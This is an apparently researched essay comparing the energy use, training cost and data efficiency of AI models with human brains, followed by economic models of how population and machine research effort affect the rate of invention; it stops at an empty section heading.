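GLM 5.2 produced the most valuable work of the five models in the study, but it was not the most efficient. Google's Gemma 4 31B used 0.097 megajoules per attempt and saved about 11 hours of expert time per megajoule, compared with 3.8 for GLM. A brain runs for about 14 hours on a megajoule, so Gemma came fairly close to the brain's efficiency. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, finished 22 per cent sooner on eight H100 chips than on one, but used 3.2 times as much energy and produced work of nearly the same value. Much of the brain's lead over GLM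 may therefore come from how people choose to run these models. No company has published comparable measurements for agents based on the leading closed models.

Making four attempts at each task used four times the energy of making one, but raised the value of the successful work by only 26 per cent. Somebody also has to recognise which of the four attempts is good.

Zeinali and colleagues then compared GLM with experts who had used AI, namely Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. These experts took about 23 per cent less time than experts without AI, and GLM matched their work only about half as often. The expert time GLM saved per megajoule fell by 65 per cent, from 3.8 hours to 1.3. Its net value per megajoule (the expert's wages for the task minus the cost of running the machine) fell by 70 per cent, from $168 to $50. A little over half of each decline occurred because the experts' work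 was better, and the rest because they finished faster.

This second comparison shows that a machine working alone adds much less once experts have AI to help them. It doesn't show that brains became more efficient, because the assisted experts also used energy in Anthropic's data centres, which the study doesn't count, and different people produced the two sets of work.

### What to count

Estimates of the energy used by a prompt depend on what is counted. Google reports 0.10 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini app if it counts only the active AI chips, and 0.24 watt-hours if it includes the rest of the server, idle machines and the building. The lower figure is also based on a sample of the busier machines in Google's most efficient data centres.

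The 206 watt-hours per success in Zeinali and colleagues' study cover GPUs, processors and memory. Bahi's typical allowance for cooling and power losses adds 13 per cent. At Google, idle machines kept ready for busy periods account for a tenth of the total. Including both raises the machine's figure to about 260 watt-hours. A human worker's laptop drawing 30 watts uses 96 watt-hours in 3.2 hours, more than the worker's brain uses.

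| What counts | Machine (watt-hours) | Person (watt-hours) | Who uses less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server only; brain only | 206 | 64 | Person, by 3.2 times |
| Server, cooling and idle machines; brain only | 260 | 64 | Person, by 4 times |
| The same; brain and laptop | 260 | 160 | Person, by 1.6 times |
| The same; whole body | 260 | 320 | Machine, by 1.2 times |
| The same; whole body and laptop | 260 | 416 | Machine, by 1.6 times |
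| The same, with half an hour of human review per attempt | 370 | 416 | Machine, by 1.1 times |
| Only energy that changes if the machine takes over | 260 | 96 | Person, by 2.7 times |

The row with human review includes the energy used by the reviewer's body and laptop in the machine's total. The half hour of review is an assumption, since Zeinali and colleagues did not measure review time. If checking each attempt took more than about 40 minutes, the machine would use more energy than the human.

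Counting food production would increase the person's total. Each joule that farms, lorries and kitchens use per joule of food eaten would add 320 watt-hours to a task. This would shift the comparison in the machine's favour in any row that includes the body.

Chip manufacture probably changes the result less. None of the per-task estimates in Bahi's database includes it, but Tomlinson and colleagues estimate that making a server emits about 2,500 kilograms of carbon dioxide, plus 150 for each GPU. If an eight-GPU server ran constantly for five years, its manufacture would add 2 or 3 grams of carbon dioxide to each of GLM's attempts, compared with about 50 grams from electricity. These figures are for older hardware, and manufacture's share would be larger if the server were often idle. A full comparison would also include training the model and educating the person.

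The last row of the table is the most relevant to the electricity supply. An expert relieved of a task still eats and thinks, so replacing the expert saves only the laptop's electricity, and all of the machine's consumption is additional. The first row is the closest match to Bostrom's claim about processing information, because it compares the brain with the hardware that does the machine's computing. In that row the brain uses less energy, but a smaller model or fewer chips can nearly close the gap.

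Price depends much less on these choices. Each of GLM's attempts cost $1.92 to run, or about $3.30 per success, while the experts' time for the same work was worth about $128 at typical wages. Half an hour of human review per attempt would add about $35 per success, roughly ten times the cost of running the model.

### The carbon footprint of a page

An earlier and much more favourable comparison counted carbon emissions. Tomlinson and colleagues concluded in 2024 that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less carbon dioxide per page of text than a human writer. They estimated about 2.2 grams for a ChatGPT query, most of it from a share of training, and 1,400 grams for a page by an American author. (These two numbers give a ratio of about 640, while the paper states 1,100 for this pair.)

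The gap is large mainly because the study counts all of an American's emissions, including those from heating and travel, during the 50 minutes it takes to write a page. Most of those emissions would occur whether or not the person was writing. The writer's laptop alone accounts for 27 grams per page, which is still about 12 times the figure for ChatGPT. The study also leaves out revision, on the grounds that both human and AI text need it. A ChatGPT query at the time was a single short exchange, whereas a task delegated to an agent now uses about 440 times as much energy as a short chat answer, by Bahi's figures.

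By contrast, *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026) cites its author's earlier research on programming, which found that language models probably emit about ten times as much carbon dioxide as manual software development on comparable tasks. Both results may be right, since software development can take many more model calls than writing a page of prose.

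Lower emissions per page don't guarantee lower emissions overall, because people may ask for many more pages. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but did not estimate its effect. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) estimated it with a model of the whole economy and climate. In its projections, some uses of AI reduce emissions, but growth in computing more than cancels the savings unless governments adopt stricter climate policies.

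## Training a model compared with raising and educating a person

Energy per task excludes the energy used to train the machine and educate the person. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, raised both when asked about AI's electricity use at an event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, counting 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he then added the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. Business leaders and environmental campaigners criticised the remark, according to *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026), but it contains a claim that can be tested with arithmetic.

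### The energy of an upbringing

A body that uses 100 watts for 25 years uses 22 megawatt-hours, including 4.4 used by the brain. The total is slightly high because small children use less than adults. Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole body because a child uses all of it to explore and gather information. He finds that the same energy would train a model with 10 billion parameters. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so at today's sustained efficiency of 10¹² FLOP per joule, that energy could train the model on about 1.3 trillion tokens.

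The largest models take far more energy to train. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 310 gigawatt-hours to train Grok 4, which it released in 2025. Epoch AI started from 246 million hours of work by H100 chips, each drawing up to 700 watts. It roughly doubled the power to include other hardware, added a fifth for cooling and power losses, and then took off a quarter because chips rarely run at full power. The number of hours comes from vague public statements by xAI, so the true energy use could be quite different.

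The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) trained its newer V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. By the six-FLOP rule, the main training run took about 10²⁵ FLOP, or 2.7 gigawatt-hours at the same efficiency. This estimate excludes the later training stages, and real training may well be less efficient, but even a few times as much energy would be a small fraction of Grok 4's total.

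| Model | Training energy | Upbringings, food only | Upbringings, all energy an American uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion parameters (Olin-Ammentorp) | 22 MWh | 1 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, main run | 2.7 GWh | 120 | 1.3 |
| Grok 4 (Epoch AI) | 310 GWh | 14,000 | 150 |

The last column uses Epoch AI's figures for total American energy use, 81 megawatt-hours per person per year. That total includes heating, transport and factories, most of which would run whether or not anyone was being educated. Altman is right that raising a person takes a lot of energy, but training a leading model takes as much as raising a hundred people or more, unless the count includes everything a rich society consumes.

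### Sharing the energy among copies

A company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for, whereas parents and teachers have to start again with every child. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes training as a large, infrequent capital expense and inference as the ongoing cost. The company can amortise the cost of training, which means spreading it over all the work the model does.

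Suppose a person works 1,800 hours a year for 40 years, or 72,000 hours in all. Their upbringing then adds about 300 watt-hours to each hour of work. The experts in Zeinali and colleagues' study took 3.2 hours per task, so it adds about 970 watt-hours per task, three times what the body uses while doing it. The model's training energy per task falls below the person's once the number of successful tasks exceeds

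$$N = \frac{fT}{970\ \text{Wh}},$$

where $T$ is the energy of the final training run and $f$ is an allowance for failed runs and experiments. With $f = 1$, Grok 4 would need 320 million tasks. Companies seldom disclose how much energy their failed runs use, so the larger values of $f$ in the table are assumptions. The last two columns give the number of users who would have to delegate one such task on each of 225 working days a year.

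| Training energy counted | Successful tasks needed | Users, if replaced after a year | Users, if replaced after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro, main run only | 2.8 million | 12,000 | 25,000 |
| Grok 4, $f = 1$ | 320 million | 1.4 million | 2.8 million |
| Grok 4, $f = 3$ | 960 million | 4.3 million | 8.5 million |
| Grok 4, $f = 10$ | 3.2 billion | 14 million | 28 million |

A person uses the same education for decades, while a model may be obsolete within months. A popular model could still plausibly reach most of these numbers, but an unpopular one could not, and most of the energy used to train it would be wasted.

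Chat answers are harder to judge because the time they save ranges from seconds to hours. If an answer saves one minute of a person's work, that minute's share of the energy used in the person's upbringing is about 5 watt-hours. Grok 4 would then need about 60 billion answers to break even, which would take two months for a service that gives a billion answers a day. If an answer saves half an hour of writing, 2 billion answers are enough, which would take two days. At Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 watt-hours per ChatGPT query, answering would use as much energy as training after about a trillion queries, or nearly three years at the same daily rate.

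Even past the break-even point, all the training electricity adds to demand on the grid, because nobody gets the 22 megawatt-hours back when a machine takes over the work.

### Words heard and tokens read

Machines compare much worse on the amount of data they learn from. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites studies finding that children have roughly adult grammar by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. At two tokens per word, DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about 16.5 trillion words, or 330,000 times as many as a child hears by that age. Reading them aloud nonstop at 200 words per minute would take 157,000 years.

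But the ratio compares a model and a child that learned different things. V4-Pro learned to write software and answer questions on law and medicine, which no five-year-old can do. A fair test of learning efficiency has to hold either the skill or the data constant.

Entrants to BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, train a language model from scratch on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition. Its standard 100-million-word collection had 29 million words of conversation with children, and the rest was mainly children's stories, film subtitles and simplified encyclopedia articles. Entrants may use other text if they keep to the word limit. The organisers also limited total reading, including repeats, to ten times the size of the collection, because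 earlier teams had improved their scores by having their models reread the text more often. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) lists the same limits for this year.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Individual people score about 90 per cent. The best result Bazin and colleagues list is from GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after training on 100 million.

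These scores may make the model look better than it is. Two thirds of its training text came from outside the BabyLM collection, and half of that was Cosmopedia, a set of texts written by a larger language model trained on far more words than any child hears. Only about a tenth of the words were speech to children.

Models do much worse on the constructions that linguists find most revealing. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, you move the second "is", which belongs to the main clause. Moving the first one would give "is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children rarely hear sentences that rule out moving the first "is", yet they learn the right rule. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on 10 million words did barely better than chance at forming questions, and that training on 50 million words didn't help.

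### Recent BabyLM results

The 2025 competition brought little progress in the 100-million-word track. The winner on language tasks averaged 58.4, while a version of GPT-BERT that the organisers had trained for comparison averaged 63.0. In the 10-million-word track, the winner was slightly ahead, by 58.3 to 57.3. Some entries matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on grammar but scored below people on tests of language understanding.

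Charpentier and colleagues also looked into testing the models with prompts alone, without first training them further on each task. They concluded that the models had been trained on too little text to learn a task reliably from a prompt. Earlier research had found that the mechanism behind this ability develops only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Training on a lot of text may therefore teach a model to learn quickly later on.

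The fourth edition has a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). Leaderboard scores have not risen sharply so far. In the 10-million-word track, an entry described in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) scored 72.3 per cent on BLiMP, which put it eighth of 127 in September. In the 100-million-word track, the best English BLiMP score in May was 80.75 per cent, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). But scores from different years are hard to compare. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) lists a version of GPT-BERT at 71.7 per cent on this year's 10-million-word leaderboard, almost ten points below its 2024 result.

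These small models take little energy to train. The organisers' 100-million-word GPT-BERT has 120 million parameters and was trained on 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats, which would take about 0.3 kilowatt-hours at 10¹² FLOP per joule. A small training run is probably a good deal less efficient than that, but even at ten times the energy it would use only 3 kilowatt-hours. A 20-watt brain uses almost 900 in five years. The model therefore uses far less energy than the child's brain, though it learns less from each word and ends up less skilled.

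### Whether evolution did the brain's training

Altman's appeal to evolution suggests that a child's 50 million words may be only the last stage of a training that began long before birth, which would help explain the gap in data. The linguist Noam Chomsky made a related argument in the 1960s. Children all arrive at much the same grammar, although what they hear is consistent with infinitely many, so he concluded that they must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Bazin and colleagues think BabyLM has neither refuted Chomsky nor proved him right, because no model has learned human-level grammar from a child-sized amount of text, but a better one still might.

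The genome is too small to list the strength of each connection in the brain, as a model file lists a model's trained parameters. It has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes in total. Olin-Ammentorp's estimate for the brain's synapses is at least 59 terabytes, over 70,000 times as much. Genes can specify how to grow a brain, what a baby pays attention to and how synapses change with experience. This is closer to an engineer's choice of design and training method than to a set of trained parameters.

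This answer refutes only the literal version of the argument. A short set of rules can wire up a great many connections, and a foal can walk within hours of birth. The BabyLM results suggest that design matters a lot, because the most successful entrants changed the model's structure or the task it trained on. Evolution may have found a much better way to learn without storing many lessons. If so, engineers could find one too, and use it without repeating evolution's trial and error.

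Altman's point is weaker as energy accounting. Raising a hundred billion people at 22 megawatt-hours each would take as much energy as about seven million Grok 4 training runs. But that energy belongs on both sides of the comparison, because AI models learned from text that some of those people wrote, and their descendants designed the chips.

### Sight, touch and conversation

Children also learn from much more than words. At Zheng and Meister's figure of 10⁹ bits per second, the senses take in about 8 × 10¹⁶ bits during the waking hours of five years. A token from a vocabulary of 130,000 carries at most 17 bits, so V4-Pro's training text contained at most 6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, a five-year-old has received about 140 times as much data as the model.

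Most of those bits are nearly useless for learning, since each moment looks much like the one before. Children born blind also learn to speak fluently, so sight can't be essential to grammar. BabyLM has tested whether pictures help models learn language, but no entry trained on images and text beat the organisers' own models in 2024, and the only one in 2025 also fell short of them. Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the form in which they supplied the images held entrants back. In any case, captioned pictures are a poor substitute for handling objects.

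The circumstances in which children hear language may matter more than the words they hear. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same grammar score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues suggest that children may respond to things a transcript doesn't capture, such as whether the speaker is their caretaker. Alternatively, models and children may learn in different ways.

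### Scarce data and learning on the job

When text is plentiful, a model's poor learning efficiency mostly means that training uses more electricity, and that electricity is shared across all copies of the model. More electricity doesn't help much when text is scarce. *BabyBabelLM* (2025), which collects child-appropriate text in many languages, cites isiXhosa, a South African language that had no public collection of this kind. The project has only about a million words for some of its languages.

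The same problem arises in fields where each data point requires an experiment. A trained model, like a trained chemist, brings general knowledge to such a field, so the relevant comparison is how many new examples each of them needs. BabyLM doesn't measure this, because its models begin with no knowledge. If the model needs more examples than the chemist, abundant machine thinking will increase the demand for experiments, and the parts of a project other than thinking will take longer.

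People also keep learning while they work. Olin-Ammentorp writes that the brain stores new information within seconds, consolidates it during sleep and changes mainly the regions involved in the experience. A standard language model's parameters stay fixed after training. Training it further on new material can damage what it learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In his 2025 review, he found no efficient way for a large model to select which parameters to update.

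Developers have partly worked around this. DeepSeek's V4 models can take in a million tokens at once, or about 500,000 words, so they can use a firm's manuals without retraining. But the text doesn't change their parameters, so the information is gone when the text is removed. DeepSeek still lists online learning, in which a model learns continuously from new data, as something for the future.

DeepSeek also trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate all of them. A school cannot combine its best pupils' skills in one person this way. A model may learn nothing from a year of use at a firm, but if its developer retrains it, every copy gets the new skills at once.

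## Population size, ability and the rate of invention

Bostrom also claims that human brain power limits the development of civilisation. If so, societies with more people, or abler people, should invent faster, which researchers can test. Most of the evidence concerns population size, because historians can estimate it much further back than ability.

### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) combines two old ideas. The first is that a larger population contains more potential inventors. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so if each person has a fixed chance of inventing something, technology improves at a rate proportional to population. The second is Thomas Malthus's argument, made around 1800, that population grows until food runs short. Better technology then increases the population rather than making people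 richer. If land accounts for a third of production, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people.

Together, these assumptions mean that a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. Kremer tested this against estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. In the best straight-line fit to his 37 data points, annual growth rises by 0.52 percentage points for every additional billion people.

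| Start of period | Population (millions) | Actual growth per year | Growth on Kremer's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.005% | 0.00% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1600 | 545 | 0% | 0.28% |
| 1850 | 1,200 | 0.40% | 0.63% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 1.58% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 2.33% |

The line accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in growth if every period counts equally, and 62 per cent if longer periods count for more. Among the periods listed before 1960, the line fits worst for the one listed under 1600, which includes the Thirty Years' War and the fall of China's Ming dynasty.

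After the 1960s the pattern broke down. For today's 8 billion people the line gives growth of more than 4 per cent a year, but actual growth is about 1 per cent and falling. (In 1960 three electrical engineers extrapolated a similar curve and calculated that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026.) Kremer argues that growth slowed because technology eventually improved faster than people could multiply, so incomes rose, and richer people have fewer children. His fuller model includes this effect, but demographers already knew about the decline when he built it, so the match is only weak evidence for the model.

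Kremer used data on population rather than inventions, so his test also depends on Malthus being right about the past. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, checked this by comparing countries between the years 1 and 1500. Countries with better technology and land had denser populations but not measurably higher incomes, as Malthus would have expected.

### How reliable the population figures are

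The estimates for after 200 BC draw on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. Earlier figures are inferred from archaeology and anthropology, and they can differ enormously. For 4000 BC, Kremer's main series has 7 million people and another series he used has 86.5 million. He got almost the same slope from both, but this offers limited reassurance because the large populations of recent centuries largely determine the slope.

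Kremer worried more about bias, because the historians who compiled the figures may have filled the gaps with a theory of their own. He thought that his main source, a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, assumed bursts of growth followed by plateaus, which would have hidden his pattern instead of creating it. Later work has provided little independent check. Hanson (2000) studied a series for world output that relies on the same atlas, and replaced only the population estimates before 10,000 BC.

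Population and its growth rate both rose ever faster, so even with perfect figures, anything else that did the same would also fit the growth rate. Kremer found that the calendar year explains almost nothing, but that some exponential functions of the year fit so well that population explains nothing more. A better test would compare places with different populations over the same period.

### Regions cut off by rising seas

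Something close to this test began around 10,000 BC, when melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between continents. The Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island then had almost no contact until about 1500. If population density had been the same everywhere at the start, the larger regions would have had more inventors.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Kremer's model |
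|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

By 1500 the regions ranked the same way in technology as in land area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if population made no difference, the five regions would have a 1 in 120 chance of falling into this order.

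That calculation assumes that every order would be equally likely if population had no effect. But a larger landmass also has more climates and more plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking. The model also predicts a population density for the Americas that is less than a sixth of the actual figure. Kremer could fit the Old World only by assuming that population affects growth about six times as strongly as it does in his world data. He attributes part of these gaps to poor data and differences in land. The comparison supports a link between population and technology, but five regions can't show how strong it is.

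### An equation for new ideas

Kremer also considered a more general equation by the economist Charles Jones. Economists call it an idea production function:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

- $A$ is the level of technology, measured by how much people can produce with given labour and land, and $dA/dt$ is how fast it rises.
- $L$ is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
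- $\delta$ is a constant for how productive each unit of effort is.
- $\lambda$ is the effect of adding researchers. If it is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. It is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work, and above 1 if they help one another enough.
- $\phi$ is the effect of existing ideas on new ones. It is positive if old ideas make new ones easier to find, and negative if people find the easy ideas first, as falling research productivity in many fields suggests.

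Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of technology:

$$g = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{\phi-1}$$

If $\phi$ is below 1, a rising $A$ pulls this rate down while a rising $L$ pushes it up. The rate stays constant only when the two effects cancel. If research effort grows at rate $n$, this requires $\lambda n = (1-\phi)g$, so

$$g = \frac{\lambda n}{1-\phi}.$$

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses $\lambda = 0.75$ and $\phi = -1.4$, with research effort growing by 4 per cent a year. Technology then improves by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year. If research effort stopped growing, progress would slow towards zero even if no researchers left.

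In this equation, brain power could limit either the level of technology or its long-run rate of improvement. With these values, doubling the number of researchers once would make technology improve 1.7 times as fast at first. The rate would then gradually return to 1.25 per cent, leaving technology only 24 per cent more advanced than it would otherwise have been. For technology to improve faster permanently, research effort would have to grow at a permanently faster rate.

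Kremer's estimates imply that population size has a much larger effect on technology than MacAskill and Moorhouse's do. He combined ancient population growth with modern economic growth to get $\lambda = 1.2$ and $\phi = 0.4$. With these values, doubling the number of people would make technology four times as advanced in the long run. The estimates differ partly because Kremer counts everyone, and population was growing by about 1 per cent a year, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse count researchers, whose numbers have grown much faster.

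The exponent $\lambda$ is the chemists' control factor for research effort, the percentage by which invention speeds up when effort rises by 1 per cent. But the equation leaves out laboratories, materials and waiting time, so it can show how much brain power matters only if we assume that these other inputs keep up. It can't show whether brain power is the main limit.

### Counting machines as researchers

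If a machine could do everything a human researcher does, research effort would be $L = H + M$, where $H$ is human effort and $M$ is the effort of machine copies, measured in human equivalents. Human effort grows slowly because people take decades to raise and educate, but machine effort could grow as fast as companies add chips and improve software.

MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, estimated in early 2025 that $M$ would grow 25-fold a year if current trends continued until machines matched human researchers. The hardware available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. The table shows what this growth would mean if machine effort began at one thousandth of human effort.

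| Year | Human effort | Machine effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.025 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.63 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 15.6 | 16.7 |

Machines would contribute almost none of the effort in the first year and most of it by the third. With $\lambda = 0.75$, invention would then be about eight times as fast as at the start, not accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

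MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade, nearly doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, machine research effort grows fivefold a year after machines match people, or about ten million-fold in ten years. They think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, even after allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

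They also write that AI effort is growing more than 500 times faster than human effort, which exaggerates the difference. A 25-fold annual increase is growth of 2,400 per cent, which is 600 times the 4 per cent growth in human effort. Measured by doubling times, about 11 weeks for machines and nearly 18 years for people, the ratio is about 80. The comparison also counts yearly improvements in the machines' hardware and software but leaves out improvements in the computers that human researchers use.

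A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as a researcher. The figure of a tenfold annual fall in cost comes partly from models that match GPT-3.5, a 2022 language model, on a test of general knowledge. Millions of cheap copies of GPT-3.5 would add almost nothing to $L$, because the model couldn't do research. Adding $H$ and $M$ also assumes that machines can do every part of the work. The number of copies depends on how much computing power companies can build.

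If machines become full substitutes, they could restore the feedback in Kremer's model, in which better technology led to more inventors. That feedback ended when people began having fewer children as they grew richer, but companies can buy more chips as they grow richer. If a 1 per cent improvement in technology leads to $k$ per cent more researchers, progress accelerates when $\lambda k$ is greater than $1-\phi$. This requires $k$ to exceed 0.5 with Kremer's values and 3.2 with MacAskill and Moorhouse's. Whether progress would accelerate therefore depends heavily on exponents that economists have not measured well.

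### The collective brain

Some anthropologists think a society's technology depends on how many people learn from one another, and doubt that inventions come mainly from individual brains. In their view, people inherit most of their skills from others and improve them slightly, often by luck. One of them, Joseph Henrich, calls a group of people who learn from one another a collective brain.

The main example in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) is Tasmania. Its people used only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived, while Australians across the strait had hundreds more. Tasmanians had also lost tools their ancestors had made. At one cave, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and no bone tools from the last 3,500 years.

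Henrich explained the losses with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners do worse than their teacher, but a few do better by luck or experiment. The average skill changes in each generation by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -a + b(0.577 + \ln N),$$

where $a$ is how far a typical learner falls short, $b$ is how much the results vary, and $N$ is the number of people who learn from one another. The skill survives only if $N$ exceeds $e^{a/b-0.577}$.

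A skill that is hard to copy, with $a/b = 8$, needs a group of about 1,700 to keep it from decaying. An easier skill, with $a/b = 7$, needs only about 600. Henrich estimated that Tasmania had about 800 effective learners of a given skill. If the rising sea reduced the group from 4,000 to 800, the harder skill would decay over generations while the easier one kept improving. This fits the archaeology, since Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer as bone tools disappeared.

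Other researchers had suggested that Tasmanians gave up fishing and warm clothing because they no longer needed them. Henrich replied by comparing the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who hunted similar animals in a colder climate. The Fuegians made nets, sewn clothing and bone-tipped arrows that took 14 steps to produce. Their population was also at least twice as large as the Tasmanians', and they had contact with larger groups to the north.

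Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, tested the idea on the fishing tools of ten Pacific island groups. They counted the kinds of tool and the working parts in each. In an example from the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counts as one part and a baited crab trap as 16. Larger populations had more kinds of tool and more complicated ones. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, while Malekula, with about 1,100, had 13. Hawaii therefore had about 250 times as many people but only about five and a half times as many kinds of tool, which suggests strongly diminishing returns to population size.

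Results from other societies are mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* reports that population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools across 40 small farming and herding societies, and that risk of food shortage had no significant additional effect. But *Tool use as adaptation* reports that risk of food shortage seems to be the better predictor among hunter-gatherers. This casts some doubt on Henrich's model, because the Tasmanians were hunter-gatherers. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* concludes that the data from both Tasmania and Oceania do not support his model.

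Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticised the model itself. In their simulations, population size made no difference if children copied only their parents or if everyone copied the most common method. Studies of small societies suggest that people learn many skills from their parents. Henrich had already considered a mixture of copying parents and copying experts, and found that copying parents slows the process without changing the threshold group size. But his formula implies that children lose no skill on average when they copy their parents, although they lose some when they copy an expert. If they lost skill in both cases, the threshold would be much higher.

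Henrich and several colleagues replied that Vaesen's team had ignored findings linking population size to rates of innovation. Laboratory evidence doesn't settle the matter either. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing earlier participants' designs. Planes flew further over the generations when each person saw one earlier design, but not when they saw two or four, perhaps because the extra designs overloaded their memory. The same paper cites a review that disputes Tasmania's decline, arguing that its people went on to make stone tools, clothes and canoes more complex than the bone tools they had lost.

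The collective-brain view is compatible with Bostrom's, since brain power includes how well people work together. It implies that connecting existing brains may help as much as adding new ones. In Henrich's formula, improvement comes from differences between learners, and if $b$ is zero, no group is large enough to improve. A million identical machine copies that make the same mistakes might therefore contribute much less than a million varied people, unless developers can make the copies try different things.

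### Similar brains, much faster growth

An obvious objection to treating brains as the limit is that a nearly constant brain seems unable to explain large changes in the rate of progress. Anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* points out that technology progressed extremely slowly for almost all of that time. Even if the modern brain is only 40,000 years old, as some researchers believe, it preceded farming by some 30,000 years. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable*, describes how living standards then hardly rose for thousands of years before soaring in less than two centuries.

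The objection weakens the explanation based on ability but not the one based on population size. By Kremer's estimates, world population rose about 750-fold between 10,000 BC and 1960, while its growth rate rose about 450-fold. Even if individual brains stayed the same throughout, the increase in their number could account for most of the acceleration.

Population size explains the Industrial Revolution less well. By Kremer's figures, income growth quadrupled from 0.5 to 2 per cent a year during the nineteenth century, while population less than doubled. Each person must have become more productive at inventing, or inventions must have become easier to turn into income. Some possible causes, such as schooling, printing and scientific societies, would count as better use of brain power, but coal, capital and secure property rights would not. The history since 1800 therefore supports Bostrom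 less strongly than earlier history does.

### Whether ability matters as well as numbers

The best-known evidence linking ability to invention comes from Finland, where almost all young men used to take a cognitive test when called up for military service. Philippe Aghion and three colleagues (2017) matched the scores with patents and with family income and education. Men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors, and scores were more strongly linked to becoming an inventor than to becoming a doctor or a lawyer. The link with invention held between brothers close in age, so family background can't explain all of it. Much of the apparent advantage of having rich parents disappeared once the team took account of test scores and the parents' education.

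High scores also increased the likelihood of inventing by more among men from richer families, which suggests that some able Finns from poorer homes never got the chance to invent. A country could therefore put more brain power into invention without raising anyone's ability. But the study counts patents, which measure a small part of progress. It also compares men with one another, and high scorers might invent more partly because they win laboratory places that others would have filled. If so, raising everyone's score would produce fewer extra inventions than the comparison suggests.

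Petra Moser and colleagues found that when Jewish chemists fled Nazi Germany for the United States, American inventors' patents rose by 31 per cent in the refugees' fields. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that when Soviet mathematicians arrived after 1991, American mathematicians in the same specialities published less and moved to lower-ranked universities, and total output did not clearly grow. The likely reason is that the number of university posts stayed roughly fixed. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite both studies as suggestive evidence that more researchers produce more research, but the second shows that able people add little when something else they need is scarce.

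### Making people cleverer

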